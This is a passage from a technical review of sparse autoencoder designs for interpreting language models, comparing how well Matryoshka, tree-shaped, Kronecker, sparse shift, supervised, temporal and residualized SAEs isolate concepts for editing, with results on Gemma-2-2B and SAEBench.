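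The researchers also compared each edited solution with the model's normal one. They measured the share of the original text that survived in the same order and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the features active in the two solutions, which is 0 if every feature is active equally often in both.

| Penalty weight λ | Original text kept | Divergence in feature use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
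| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The increase from 62.2% to 74.9% means that the edit had its intended effect more often. The theorem is about unintended effects, which the divergence in the table measures more directly. At the strictest penalty, the divergence was only 4% lower than with no penalty. At the two intermediate penalties it was higher, even though overlap between the directions fell steadily as the penalty grew. If overlap were the main cause of the unintended effects, the divergence should have fallen steadily too.

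The stable accuracy is also weak evidence of isolation. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, whether the letter-writer is called Mike or Jason does not affect how many pages he writes. Accuracy was also just as stable without the penalty. A harder test would edit something the calculation uses, such as a unit or a price, and check that only the steps depending on it change.

Other concepts gave mixed results. When the researchers swapped animals, the right animal appeared in 90.6% of solutions without the penalty and 93.4% with the strictest one, while accuracy rose from 62.8% to 72.5%. The divergence fell from 0.259 to 0.246, with overlapping confidence intervals. For locations, the divergence fell more, from 0.236 to 0.182, but the new location seldom appeared because solutions rarely mention where a problem takes place. Repeating the experiment with names in Llama 3.2 1B supported the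 main result. Stricter penalties made the new name appear more often, and the two strictest removed the old name more reliably.

In another swap, Miller and colleagues replaced the "Mike" feature with one for aquariums and fish tanks. The model then wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer of 624 pages. They present this as a well-isolated edit that the model adapted to its context. The swap also shows that a feature's effect can depend on the sentence, since a feature that normally fires on aquariums produced a person's name.

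Retraining makes it hard to attribute the gains to geometry alone. Each penalty had its own SAE and a single retrained language model, so the confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs. The later layers also adapted to the frozen decoder, so they could learn to use its directions. The results therefore don't show that adding the same penalty to an SAE for an unchanged model would improve edits. The RAVEL scores of OrtSAE and C²R are closer evidence for that case, and they showed no gain.

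### How small can the overlap get?

A space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations, can't hold 65,536 perpendicular directions. The Welch bound gives the smallest possible overlap. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs, including each direction with itself, add up to at least n²/d. Each direction's cosine with itself is 1, so subtracting those leaves an average per feature of at least

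n/d − 1 = 65,536/2,304 − 1 ≈ 27.4

This is the smallest possible value of (n − 1)μ, the factor in the theorem. Random directions have an expected value of (n − 1)/d, or about 28.4, so the best possible arrangement is only 3.5% better than a random one. Trained SAEs can have much more overlap than random directions, so a penalty can help, but the gains stop near that level.

At a value of 27.4, the theorem gives almost no information about a realistic edit. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities can never exceed 2, but the edit's term in the bound is at least ½ × 27.4 × ‖A‖²δ², which exceeds 2 once ‖A‖δ is above 0.38. The bound is therefore uninformative for any edit meant to change the logits by more than 0.38. Raising one token's logit by that amount multiplies its odds by only about 1.5, and replacing one name with another usually takes a far larger change.

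Miller and colleagues also ran a simulation in which less overlap did reduce the mismatch, but it used only 12 directions in 8 dimensions, where the best possible arrangement has 64% less overlap than a random one.

Using fewer directions also reduces overlap. With the strictest penalty, Miller and colleagues' SAE used about two thirds as many features as it did without a penalty. If a full dictionary of 65,536 lost a third of its features, the floor would fall from 27.4 to about 18, even if the remaining directions were arranged no better than before. Concepts that only the lost features represented would no longer be available to edit.

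### What thresholds and encoders change

The theorem's bound is so large because it assumes a readout with no threshold. The 27.4 is the sum of the squares of 65,535 cosines, which are typically about 0.02. If 20 concepts are present at strength 1 and the directions are random, they typically shift the reading of an absent concept by about 0.09. A readout that ignores anything below 0.5 would almost never respond to that, but it would respond to interference from a single close neighbor with a cosine of 0.6. For such a readout, the few largest cosines matter much more than the average, so OrtSAE's penalty on nearest neighbors is better targeted than a penalty on coherence.

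A readout also doesn't have to use the decoder directions. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a later layer measures the second concept along w₂ = (0, 1.25) instead of f₂. The dot product of w₂ with f₂ is 1 and with f₁ is 0, so the reading depends only on the second concept. The activation (2.7, 0.9) gives a reading of 1.125, and ablating the first feature leaves this unchanged, although f₁ and f₂ still have a cosine of 0.6.

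SAE encoders learn to do something similar, as Costa and Tolooshams (2026) found in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. They defined the effective interference between two features as

cosine of their directions × how often both fire × average product of their values when both fire

By this measure, two features whose directions have high cosine similarity don't interfere if they never fire together. The researchers trained several kinds of SAE with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M. In versions whose encoder had to use the decoder's directions, overall overlap between directions rose during training, while effective interference fell from an early peak. Training had mainly separated the features that fired together.

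Ordinary SAEs, whose encoder has its own weights, kept much more overlap. The cross terms between features, added up in absolute value, came to about 40–50% of the reconstruction's squared length. Features that often fired strongly together tended to have decoder directions that pointed partly the same way. But the encoder weights of one were nearly perpendicular to the decoder direction of the other, like w₂ and f₁ in the example, so the SAE could detect the features separately without separating their decoder directions.

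This weakens the case for forcing decoder directions apart, but it doesn't show that edits stay isolated when the directions overlap. The language model's later layers don't use the SAE's encoder, and Costa and Tolooshams caution that their measure doesn't establish effects on behavior. The measure also weights each pair of features by how often they fire together in ordinary text. Steering can activate a feature in contexts where it would never normally fire, so overlap that training didn't penalize could then affect the edit.

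Duan tested more directly whether overlap predicts side effects, using 300 features from existing SAEs in each of four language models. For each feature, he measured crowding, the average absolute cosine with its nearest neighbors. In GPT-2 Small, steering a more crowded feature changed more features at a later layer, with a rank correlation of 0.47. He also tried to predict the number of changed features from several geometric measures together, which gave these correlations between predictions and results:

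| Model | Correlation using geometry alone |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.33 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.09 |

Geometry thus predicts side effects to some extent in most of these models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-70M, however, the best single predictor was the size of a feature's direct effect on the output logits, rather than crowding.

Duan then tested whether geometry predicts which features are clean. He fitted a predictor to some of the features he had measured, used it to rank the others, and steered the highest and lowest ranked on new passages. In GPT-2 Small, steering the features predicted to be clean changed 3.5 later features per unit of effect, compared with 4.0 for those predicted to be messy. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0.440 and 0.444, a difference well within chance. Both comparisons are between features in the same dictionary, and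 crowded features may differ from isolated ones in other ways, such as how specific their concepts are. Moving a crowded feature's direction away from its neighbors might therefore leave its side effects unchanged.

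## Do nested and tree-shaped dictionaries keep general and specific features apart?

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and the best ablation scores in Jin and colleagues' comparison. They change which features have to reconstruct the activation, rather than penalizing the angles between decoder directions. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues designed them for pairs of concepts such as "punctuation mark" and "comma", where the specific concept never occurs without the general one (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

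### Making the first features work alone

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, keeps its features in a fixed order and has a series of cut-offs, the last of which is the full width of the dictionary. The encoder computes the feature values once, as usual. The decoder then makes one reconstruction from the features up to the first cut-off, another from those up to the second, and so on. Apart from a small term that revives unused features, the loss is the sum of all the errors:

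L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − (c + z₁f₁ + … + zₘfₘ)‖², summing over the cut-offs m

The features before the first cut-off are included in every reconstruction, so training lowers the loss most by using them for common, general concepts and leaving the detail to later features.

The earlier toy model of absorption shows why this helps. Suppose its general concept g and its specific concept h have one feature each, with a cut-off after each feature. Together, the two features reconstruct g + h perfectly at any degree of absorption δ. But the first feature alone gives only (1 − δ)g, with a squared error of

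‖g + h − (1 − δ)g‖² = 1 + δ²

Both concepts are present in 5% of inputs, so this error averages 0.05 without absorption and 0.10 with full absorption. The L1 penalty, summed over both reconstructions, falls by only 0.10λδ. Ignoring shrinkage, the loss is therefore lowest at δ = λ, whereas an ordinary SAE would reach full absorption at δ = 1. With λ = 0.1, ablating the general feature on g + h removes 90% of g, compared with none in an ordinary SAE.

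This only works if a cut-off separates the two features. If both come before the first cut-off, every reconstruction includes both, and absorption lowers the training loss as much as it did before. Bussmann and colleagues ran their own toy experiment with 20 concepts arranged in a tree. They drew new cut-offs at random for every batch, which separates any given pair some of the time. The ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions almost exactly.

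### Results on Gemma-2-2B

For their main experiments, Bussmann and colleagues trained 65,536-feature SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with fixed cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The table compares them with BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

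The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, because absorption is one way an ordinary SAE lowers its error. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about equally well from either kind of reconstruction. Training took about 50% longer with five cut-offs.

In a similar SAE with 36,864 features, about 22 of the 32 features active on an average token came from the first sixteenth of the dictionary. Widening the dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved most scores or left them stable, while other designs often got worse. Bussmann and colleagues found no advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on models trained to play board games, where the correct concepts are known. On these models, Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs above an L0 of about 150. They suggest that such an L0 is too high for a model whose activations have only 512 dimensions.

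The absorption test uses only one kind of hierarchy, words and their first letters, and doesn't measure the effects of edits. The evidence on edits comes from spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), where Matryoshka SAEs clearly beat all six alternatives. Neither test covers effects in later layers, and Bussmann and colleagues did not steer the model or check how edits changed the text it generated. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same features recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

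### Narrow inner dictionaries merge concepts

Chanin and colleagues object that the first part of a Matryoshka dictionary is effectively a very narrow SAE, so its features are prone to hedging. In the toy example, the best direction for the first feature alone is again g + 0.2h. The full dictionary pulls this direction back towards g, because the second feature can't subtract the unwanted h when only g is present.

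Their remedy, the balance Matryoshka SAE, multiplies the loss of each inner reconstruction by a weight β. It is an ordinary SAE when β = 0 and a standard Matryoshka SAE when β = 1. The table shows separate calculations of how β affects absorption and hedging in the toy example. The absorption column assumes λ = 0.1, and the hedging column ignores the sparsity penalty.

| Weight β | Share of g left after ablating the general feature on g + h (absorption) | Amount of h subtracted by the same ablation on g alone (hedging) |
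|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Very large | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A larger weight makes ablation of the general concept more complete but increases the side effect on the specific one. Chanin and colleagues found that hedging and absorption can partly cancel, because hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder weights and absorption subtracts some. In a toy model with one general concept and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect features.

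They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features and five levels on Gemma-2-2B. The full dictionary had a weight of 1, and each inner level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. With a multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, the SAE beat both the ordinary SAE and the standard Matryoshka SAE on TPP, splitting and probing with a few features, and absorption stayed low.

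SCR, however, improved with heavier inner weights. Chanin and colleagues could not explain this, since SCR and TPP are supposed to measure the same property. They trained ten SAEs for each setting, so chance differences between runs are an unlikely cause. Bussmann and colleagues had also found that giving the smaller dictionaries less weight lowered SCR and increased absorption. The best weight for editing therefore depends on which test one trusts. A single weight may also be inadequate, because different pairs of concepts can need different weights.

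### A Matryoshka SAE for images

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) applies nesting to CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space. Each reconstruction can use features from anywhere in the dictionary, but the number that may be active differs. One uses the 64 strongest features for the input, the next uses the 128 strongest, and so on up to the whole dictionary. No group of features is set aside for general concepts, so the argument about separating g from h doesn't carry over directly.

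The edits changed what CLIP's vectors matched. For a photo of an Irish police vehicle, the researchers raised a "germany" feature from 0.3 to 20 and then to 30. The original photo remained the closest match in the image collection, but its distance grew, and a German police vehicle became the second closest.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited the input to a classifier that predicts gender from CLIP vectors of celebrity photos. Raising the "bearded" or "glasses" feature pushed the prediction towards male, and raising "blonde" pushed it towards female. They take this as evidence of associations the classifier learned, but the features themselves could also cause the shifts. If glasses are more common on men in the training images, the "glasses" feature may include some of the direction for "male", and raising it would shift the prediction even if the classifier ignored glasses. Measuring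 how each edit changes the output of a separate gender probe would help tell these explanations apart.

The edits are a few examples from one SAE, with no comparison to an SAE without nesting, so they don't show that nesting made them work. This SAE is also far less sparse than those for language models. About 17% of its 6,144 features, or roughly 1,050, are active on an average image, which is more than the 768 dimensions of a CLIP vector. Only 140 of its features passed all the checks for matching a named concept, compared with 238 for a TopK SAE with 64 active features.

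### Giving each general feature its own small dictionary

A language-model Matryoshka SAE encourages general features to come first, but it doesn't record which specific features belong to them. Its "comma" feature could still fire while "punctuation mark" is silent. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, make that impossible by attaching a small SAE to every top-level feature:

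1. A top-level TopK SAE picks 32 features, such as "dog".
2. For each of them, a learned map reduces the activation to four or eight dimensions.
3. A small SAE with 16 or 64 features picks one feature in that reduced space, such as the one for corgis.
4. The reconstruction adds up the top-level directions and the chosen details.

The direction for a corgi is the direction for "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The loss includes the error from using only the top-level features, with a weight of 0.1, so these features have to be useful without the more specific ones.

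It also includes a bi-orthogonality penalty, which pushes each top-level feature's encoder weights to be perpendicular to the other top-level features' decoder directions, like w₂ and f₁ in the two-dimensional example. If all the features met this condition, ablating one top-level feature would not change the SAE's readings of the others, though it might still change how the language model's later layers read them. Muchane and colleagues were unsure whether the penalty made features easier to combine, but it kept features from going unused.

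On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level features. They also had less absorption, and it grew more slowly with width. Their features carried over between languages somewhat better. When the researchers compared the eight strongest features on an English text with the eight strongest on its French translation, an average of 8.4 features appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for ordinary SAEs.

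Muchane and colleagues didn't measure the side effects of any edit. They came closest when they noted that adding one top-level direction, for news outlets, to the residual stream promotes tokens such as "Forbes" and "Reuters". The structure suggests a natural edit, swapping "corgi" for "greyhound" under the same "dog" feature. Ablating only "dog" would be riskier because it would leave "corgi" active without "dog", a combination that the SAE never produces in training.

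### Learning which features belong together

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) allows several levels of features and determines the links between them during training. Each feature below the top level can have a parent at a higher level, and the SAE sets the feature's value to zero whenever the parent's value is zero. At regular intervals, training reassigns features that have not activated for more than ten million tokens, favoring parents with a large accumulated error.

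Under this rule, a linked parent can't be inactive while its child is active, which is what happens in full absorption. Partial absorption is still possible, because a parent with an activation of 0.01 satisfies the rule even if the child supplies almost all of the general concept. Tree SAEs therefore also use the Matryoshka loss, with one reconstruction for each level.

The researchers trained SAEs with about 24,000 features on GPT-2 Small. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar rates of absorption and splitting, much lower than TopK's, and Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka or TopK SAEs. They also tested a rival hierarchical design from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed activations best but had more absorption and splitting than TopK.

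Cao and colleagues also show that firing together is weak evidence of a hierarchy. One feature fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". By the usual test, its children included a feature for words like "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature also fired weakly on those words. So they added a second condition. They trained a probe to detect when the child fires, then checked that the parent's and child's decoder directions both pointed towards the probe's direction. Tree SAEs had more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs, but some of their links still failed.

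Wrong links could cause unintended edits. If the political feature were a child of the time feature in the tree, ablating time and then applying the rule would also turn off the political feature. Cao and colleagues didn't test any edits in these experiments, so their results don't show how often this happens. The rigid structure also leaves many features unused.

### Features that need two conditions

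KronSAE, which Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, builds every feature from two simpler detectors. The encoder is divided into groups called heads. Each head has m base detectors, with readings uᵢ, and n extension detectors, with readings vⱼ. Every pair of them defines a feature with the value

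zᵢⱼ = √(uᵢvⱼ) if both readings are positive, and 0 otherwise

Detector readings of 4 and 1 give a feature value of 2, while readings of 4 and −1 give 0. TopK then keeps the largest values. With 1,024 heads and four detectors of each of the two types per head, 8,192 detectors produce 16,384 features.

On Gemma-2-2B, KronSAEs tended to have less absorption than TopK SAEs and similar splitting. In tests that included Qwen2.5-1.5B, some versions cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% and lost less than 1% of the explained variance. Kurochkin and colleagues could combine KronSAE with Matryoshka because KronSAE changes the encoder and Matryoshka changes the loss. The combination produced features that were easier to describe than those from Matryoshka alone, and it reconstructed activations about as well.

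The researchers measured reconstruction, absorption and interpretability but did not test edits. The obvious risk for editing is that each feature combines properties, such as color and shape. A head with three color detectors and three shape detectors would reproduce the nine-feature dictionary of colored shapes, with no feature for red alone. Zeroing the "red" detector would turn off all three red features, but it would remove their shapes too. Giving the "red" detector's reading to "blue" could change the color and keep the shape, provided that the decoder directions for "red square" and "blue square" differ only in color. They do at first, because each decoder direction is initialized as the sum of a base and an extension direction, but training can then move each one separately.

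## Does extra training information help?

All the designs so far train on single activations, with no information about which concepts a text contains. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that data alone are not enough to recover the underlying concepts in general.

### Why data alone are not enough

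Suppose that the strengths of two concepts, tense (t) and sentiment (s), vary independently and follow the same bell curve around zero. Now define two mixtures:

u = (t + s)/√2 and v = (t − s)/√2

The mixtures u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve as t and s. Data generated from either pair therefore have the same distribution, so no training method can identify the right pair from the data alone. If a method learns u and v, every edit to u changes both tense and sentiment.

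The theorem extends this to any two or more independent, continuous concepts. There are infinitely many ways to mix every concept into every new variable without changing the distribution of the data.

However, the theorem covers data that depend on the concepts in any way, while SAEs are designed for activations that are sums of directions, with few concepts present at once. If tense and sentiment were usually absent, u and v would both be nonzero whenever either concept was present alone, so a sparsity penalty would favor t and s. Locatello and colleagues accept that such built-in preferences can make recovery possible if they suit the data. Sparsity doesn't always suit language, since absorption and composition both make a dictionary sparser. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets and found that random seeds and training settings mattered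 more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) names the ways out as explicit supervision, implicit supervision and built-in preferences. Four kinds of SAE use extra information to supply an assumption that single activations lack:

| Extra information | Assumption |
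|---|---|
| Pairs of texts | the two texts differ in only some concepts |
| Concept labels | someone has already named the right concepts |
| Order of tokens | topic changes more slowly than grammar |
| Activations at an earlier layer | the useful features describe what later layers add |

### Training on differences between texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) trains an autoencoder on the difference δ between the activations of two texts. Its example pairs a pretty pink frame with an ugly grey one. The frames also differ in texture but are both round, so three of the five concepts change. Papers use the abbreviation SSAE both for this design and for supervised sparse autoencoders, which are a different design.

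The encoder has no ReLU, so a feature can be negative when its concept gets weaker. Training minimizes ‖δ − δ̂‖² while keeping the average number of nonzero features at or below a limit β. In practice, the researchers limit the sum of the features' absolute values instead.

They prove that the best solution recovers the direction of every concept that varies within pairs, up to order and scale, under these conditions:

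- Activations depend linearly on the concepts.
- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there are no more of these concepts than dimensions.
- The changes in the data span the whole space of varying concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes in every other varying concept.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, so two concepts that change together don't keep a fixed ratio.

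The SAE must also have exactly one feature per varying concept, and β must equal the true average number of changes.

The condition on sizes matters for absorption. In the earlier toy model of absorption, where both concepts always have strength 1, random pairs of inputs give:

| Concepts that differ | Share of pairs | Active features with correct directions | Active features with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
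| Neither | 60.5% | 0 | 0 |
| General only | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 7.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Specific only | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | 0.47 | 0.415 |

Absorption still makes the dictionary sparser when training uses differences. If the two concepts changed by different amounts whenever they changed together, the absorbed dictionary would need two features for those pairs. Its average would then rise to 0.49, and the correct dictionary would be sparser. Concepts that are either present or absent, such as past tense, may not vary enough in strength for this to happen.

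Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B and measured detection with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). When one of two correlated concepts changed in each pair of words, sparse shift autoencoders scored 0.90 and a Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.58. On four datasets of real text, they beat the best ordinary SAE by only 0.01 to 0.07. Mueller and colleagues, who include two of the method's designers, found that its MCC stayed steady even when two concepts were perfectly correlated in training. The method's guarantee can't explain this result, because perfectly correlated concepts always change together.

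To test edits, the researchers compared each decoder direction with the true difference between two texts that differed in one concept. This test is sensitive to side effects because a direction that included other concepts would point away from the true difference. Sparse shift autoencoders generally did best, especially when concepts were correlated or changed together. A direction for turning English into French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. In generated text, the sparse shift autoencoder's gender direction produced mostly female pronouns at a lower strength than the Gemma Scope feature needed. The researchers counted only pronouns, so this result doesn't show whether the edit had fewer side effects. A later section covers how selective these features are when steered.

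The theory only partly explains these results. When the researchers gave the autoencoder more features than there were varying concepts, MCC fell substantially but steering accuracy rose. They tested the method on pairs made to contrast particular concepts, though they suggest that any two prompts can form a pair. Across random pairs of ordinary texts, nearly every concept would vary in at least one pair, so there would probably be more varying concepts than dimensions.

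### Assigning features to labeled concepts

A supervised SAE doesn't have to find the right concepts because a person chooses them. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* applies this approach to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 by editing the numerical representation of the prompt. Each concept, such as blond hair or holding a gun, has its own block of ten numbers. The block is all zeros if the prompt lacks the concept, and otherwise takes the same learned values in every prompt.

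This version needs no encoder or sparsity penalty because the labels determine which blocks are active. Training adjusts only the blocks' values and the decoder to reduce the reconstruction error. Training on about 1,500 prompts took 12 minutes on one graphics processor.

To change brown hair to blond, the experimenter zeroes the block for brown and fills in the learned values for blond. The researchers tried this on scenes whose training prompts had no characters with both blond hair and blue eyes. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair color changed correctly in all of them.

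The researchers warn that hair color may be an easy case and that edits sometimes changed other parts of the image. Some of these unwanted changes could arise because the image generator receives the decoder's output without the reconstruction error. The researchers don't claim to match the best image-editing methods.

AlignSAE adds labels to an SAE that has already had ordinary training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, first fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people, then froze it. Their SAE has 10,000 free features and six reserved ones, for questions about birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Its second stage of training adds three terms to the loss:

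- A binding term makes the reserved feature for the question's topic the most active of the six.
- A separation term penalizes squared covariances between reserved and free features.
- An answer term trains a small network to predict the first token of the answer from the value of the correct reserved feature.

To test edits, the researchers asked about one fact, such as a person's university, and added the decoder direction for another, such as their major. An edit succeeded if the model answered with that person's actual major. At layer 6, the success rate was 54% at strength 1, 85% at strength 2 and 23% at strength 10. The strength 2 figure is 84.7% in the paper's detailed results but 94.8% in its abstract. Most failures at strength 2 were still answers of the right kind, such as the wrong university when the edit targeted the university.

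The next table shows the results of leaving out each term. Detection is the share of questions with unfamiliar wording for which the correct reserved feature was the most active, and chance is 17%. The table reports edit success at the best strength for each version.

| Version | Detection | Edit success | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 91% | 85% | 2 |
| No binding term | 17% | 5% | 0.1 |
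| No separation term | 69% | 5% | 10 |
| No answer term | 17% | 72% | 100 |

Features that identified the topic did not always control the answer, and vice versa. Without the separation term, the features usually identified the topic but almost never controlled the answer. Without the answer term, they identified the topic no better than chance but could still control the answer when applied at very high strength.

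The gap was even wider for questions that combine two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of Barbara's mentor?" The reserved features identified both relations every time, but edits succeeded in only 7.9% of cases, compared with at most 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. Yang and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on attention to many earlier tokens, which an edit at one position can't fully redirect.

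These tests provide little evidence about containment. The edit changes which question the model answers, and the researchers didn't check whether it also disturbs answers about other facts. They did ask a language model to rate freely generated text from 1 to 5. Average fluency was 2.1 at steering strength 10 and 2.0 without steering. The coherence rating was already at the minimum of 1.0 without steering, so it couldn't have fallen.

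With labels, an experimenter knows which feature to edit without searching a dictionary. But labels don't help the experimenter discover other concepts. The image SAE can edit only concepts that someone listed in advance. AlignSAE also keeps free features, but someone still has to work out what they mean. Probes and difference-of-means vectors can use the same labels, and a later section compares these simpler methods with SAEs.

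### Using the order of tokens

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) uses token order, which requires no labels, to separate general meaning from local detail. The method relies on general meaning changing more slowly across a text. For example, a text about plant biology usually stays on that topic from one word to the next, while the grammatical role changes constantly.

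Their SAE reserves the first 20% of its features for high-level information. As in a Matryoshka SAE, these features must reconstruct the activation alone, and the full dictionary must reconstruct it too. An additional term compares the high-level features zₜ at one token with those at the previous token, zₜ₋₁. For text i in a batch, it is

−log [ exp(cos(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾)) ]

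plus a matching term with the roles of the two tokens reversed. The loss is low when neighboring tokens in the same text have similar high-level features and tokens from different texts don't. Without the comparison between texts, the features could satisfy the loss by staying constant everywhere.

On Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs explained 75% of the variance, the same as Matryoshka SAEs. Probes on a few of their features were better at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and no worse or only slightly worse at identifying parts of speech.

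Bhalla and colleagues then steered 30 features at strengths from 10 to 15,000, keeping the reconstruction error. A language model rated whether the text contained the concept and was coherent. Temporal SAEs had a better trade-off between the two than Matryoshka SAEs. For example, steering a medical case report feature with the temporal SAE still produced a readable case report at a strength where the Matryoshka SAE led to repeated digits. The researchers suggest that steering usually keeps a feature active over a whole text, which is normal for a temporal feature but unusual for one that fires on single words.

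The features being compared don't always match, which weakens the comparison. One temporal feature was about the words "Colorado" and "colon", but its counterpart in one Matryoshka SAE was about Ohio. That SAE also had more specific descriptions, which the researchers acknowledge may have lowered its scores. The ratings would reflect incoherent text but not a change in an unrelated concept.

Temporal training is also unlikely to separate two concepts that both persist through a text, because a feature that combined a scientific topic with a formal tone would be just as stable as two separate features. It didn't reduce absorption either. The average rate was 0.24, compared with 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs, a small difference given the spread. The paper's text reports fewer split features, but its table shows slightly more, at 2.19 compared with 1.96.

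Unlike supervised SAEs, temporal SAEs can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. Researchers used them to compare preferred and rejected responses in a dataset Anthropic published for training models to be harmless. Features for formal language and transition words were more active on the rejected responses. This led the researchers to notice that rejected responses were longer, averaging 49 tokens compared with 38 for preferred ones. A model trained on the data might therefore learn to avoid long answers.

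### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

Much of the residual stream passes from layer to layer with little change, so SAEs trained separately on several layers learn many of the same features. Edits at several layers can then duplicate or cancel one another. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fit a linear map with a constant, Ah + c, that predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier one, h. They train the later SAE only on the residual:

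r = h′ − (Ah + c)

where h′ is the later activation. To reconstruct h′, they apply the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the SAE's output.

This information concerns redundancy between layers and doesn't indicate which concepts are right. Within each residual, training is the same as for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, so the SAE can still mix or split concepts.

The main test replaced the activations at several layers with reconstructions, without editing any features. In Gemma-2-9B, replacing the activations at four to seven layers at once raised the prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualized SAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones. In Pythia-1.4B, residualized SAEs did better in this test only with 160 or more active features per layer. Their reconstructions explained less of the variance at every sparsity level, so where they did better, they must have kept more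 of the information that the model's predictions depend on.

The comparison is uneven because a reconstruction at the fourth layer also depends on features from the three layers before it, so it can use about four times as many active features as an ordinary SAE's reconstruction can. The benefit also matters less for edits that add back the reconstruction error, because the SAE then leaves the model's output unchanged when no feature is edited.

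Ablations gave mixed results. On Gemma-2-9B, removing features at every selected layer gave residualized SAEs a targeted probe perturbation score of 0.252, compared with 0.220 for ordinary SAEs. When Poduval and colleagues fixed the total number of ablated features across all layers, the scores were almost equal, at 0.118 and 0.121. On spurious correlation removal in Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs did better at every sparsity level. With 160 active features per layer and ablations at all four layers, residualized SAEs scored −0.124 and ordinary SAEs −0.013. A negative score means the ablation made the classifier less accurate, so the researchers suggest that removing residualized features at several layers can also remove information the classifier needs.

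## Which designs win on shared benchmarks, and can the benchmarks be trusted?

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduced one of the designs. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs and compared them on SAEBench, a shared set of tests. The SAEs covered seven designs (ReLU, p-annealing, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, and target L0 values from 20 to 640. Each was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, at a middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M. The results don't cover designs that penalize overlap between decoder directions, such as OrtSAE and C²R.

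### Results by design

With 65,000 features on Gemma-2-2B and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and the highest scores on spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and RAVEL. ReLU SAEs did worst on all four measures. Matryoshka SAEs led by 30–40% on SCR and absorption.

The designs ranked differently on reconstruction, which Karvonen and colleagues measured by how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, p-annealing and ReLU still trailed, but the other designs were about equal. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* also reports that newer designs reconstruct activations better but don't seem to detect concepts any better.

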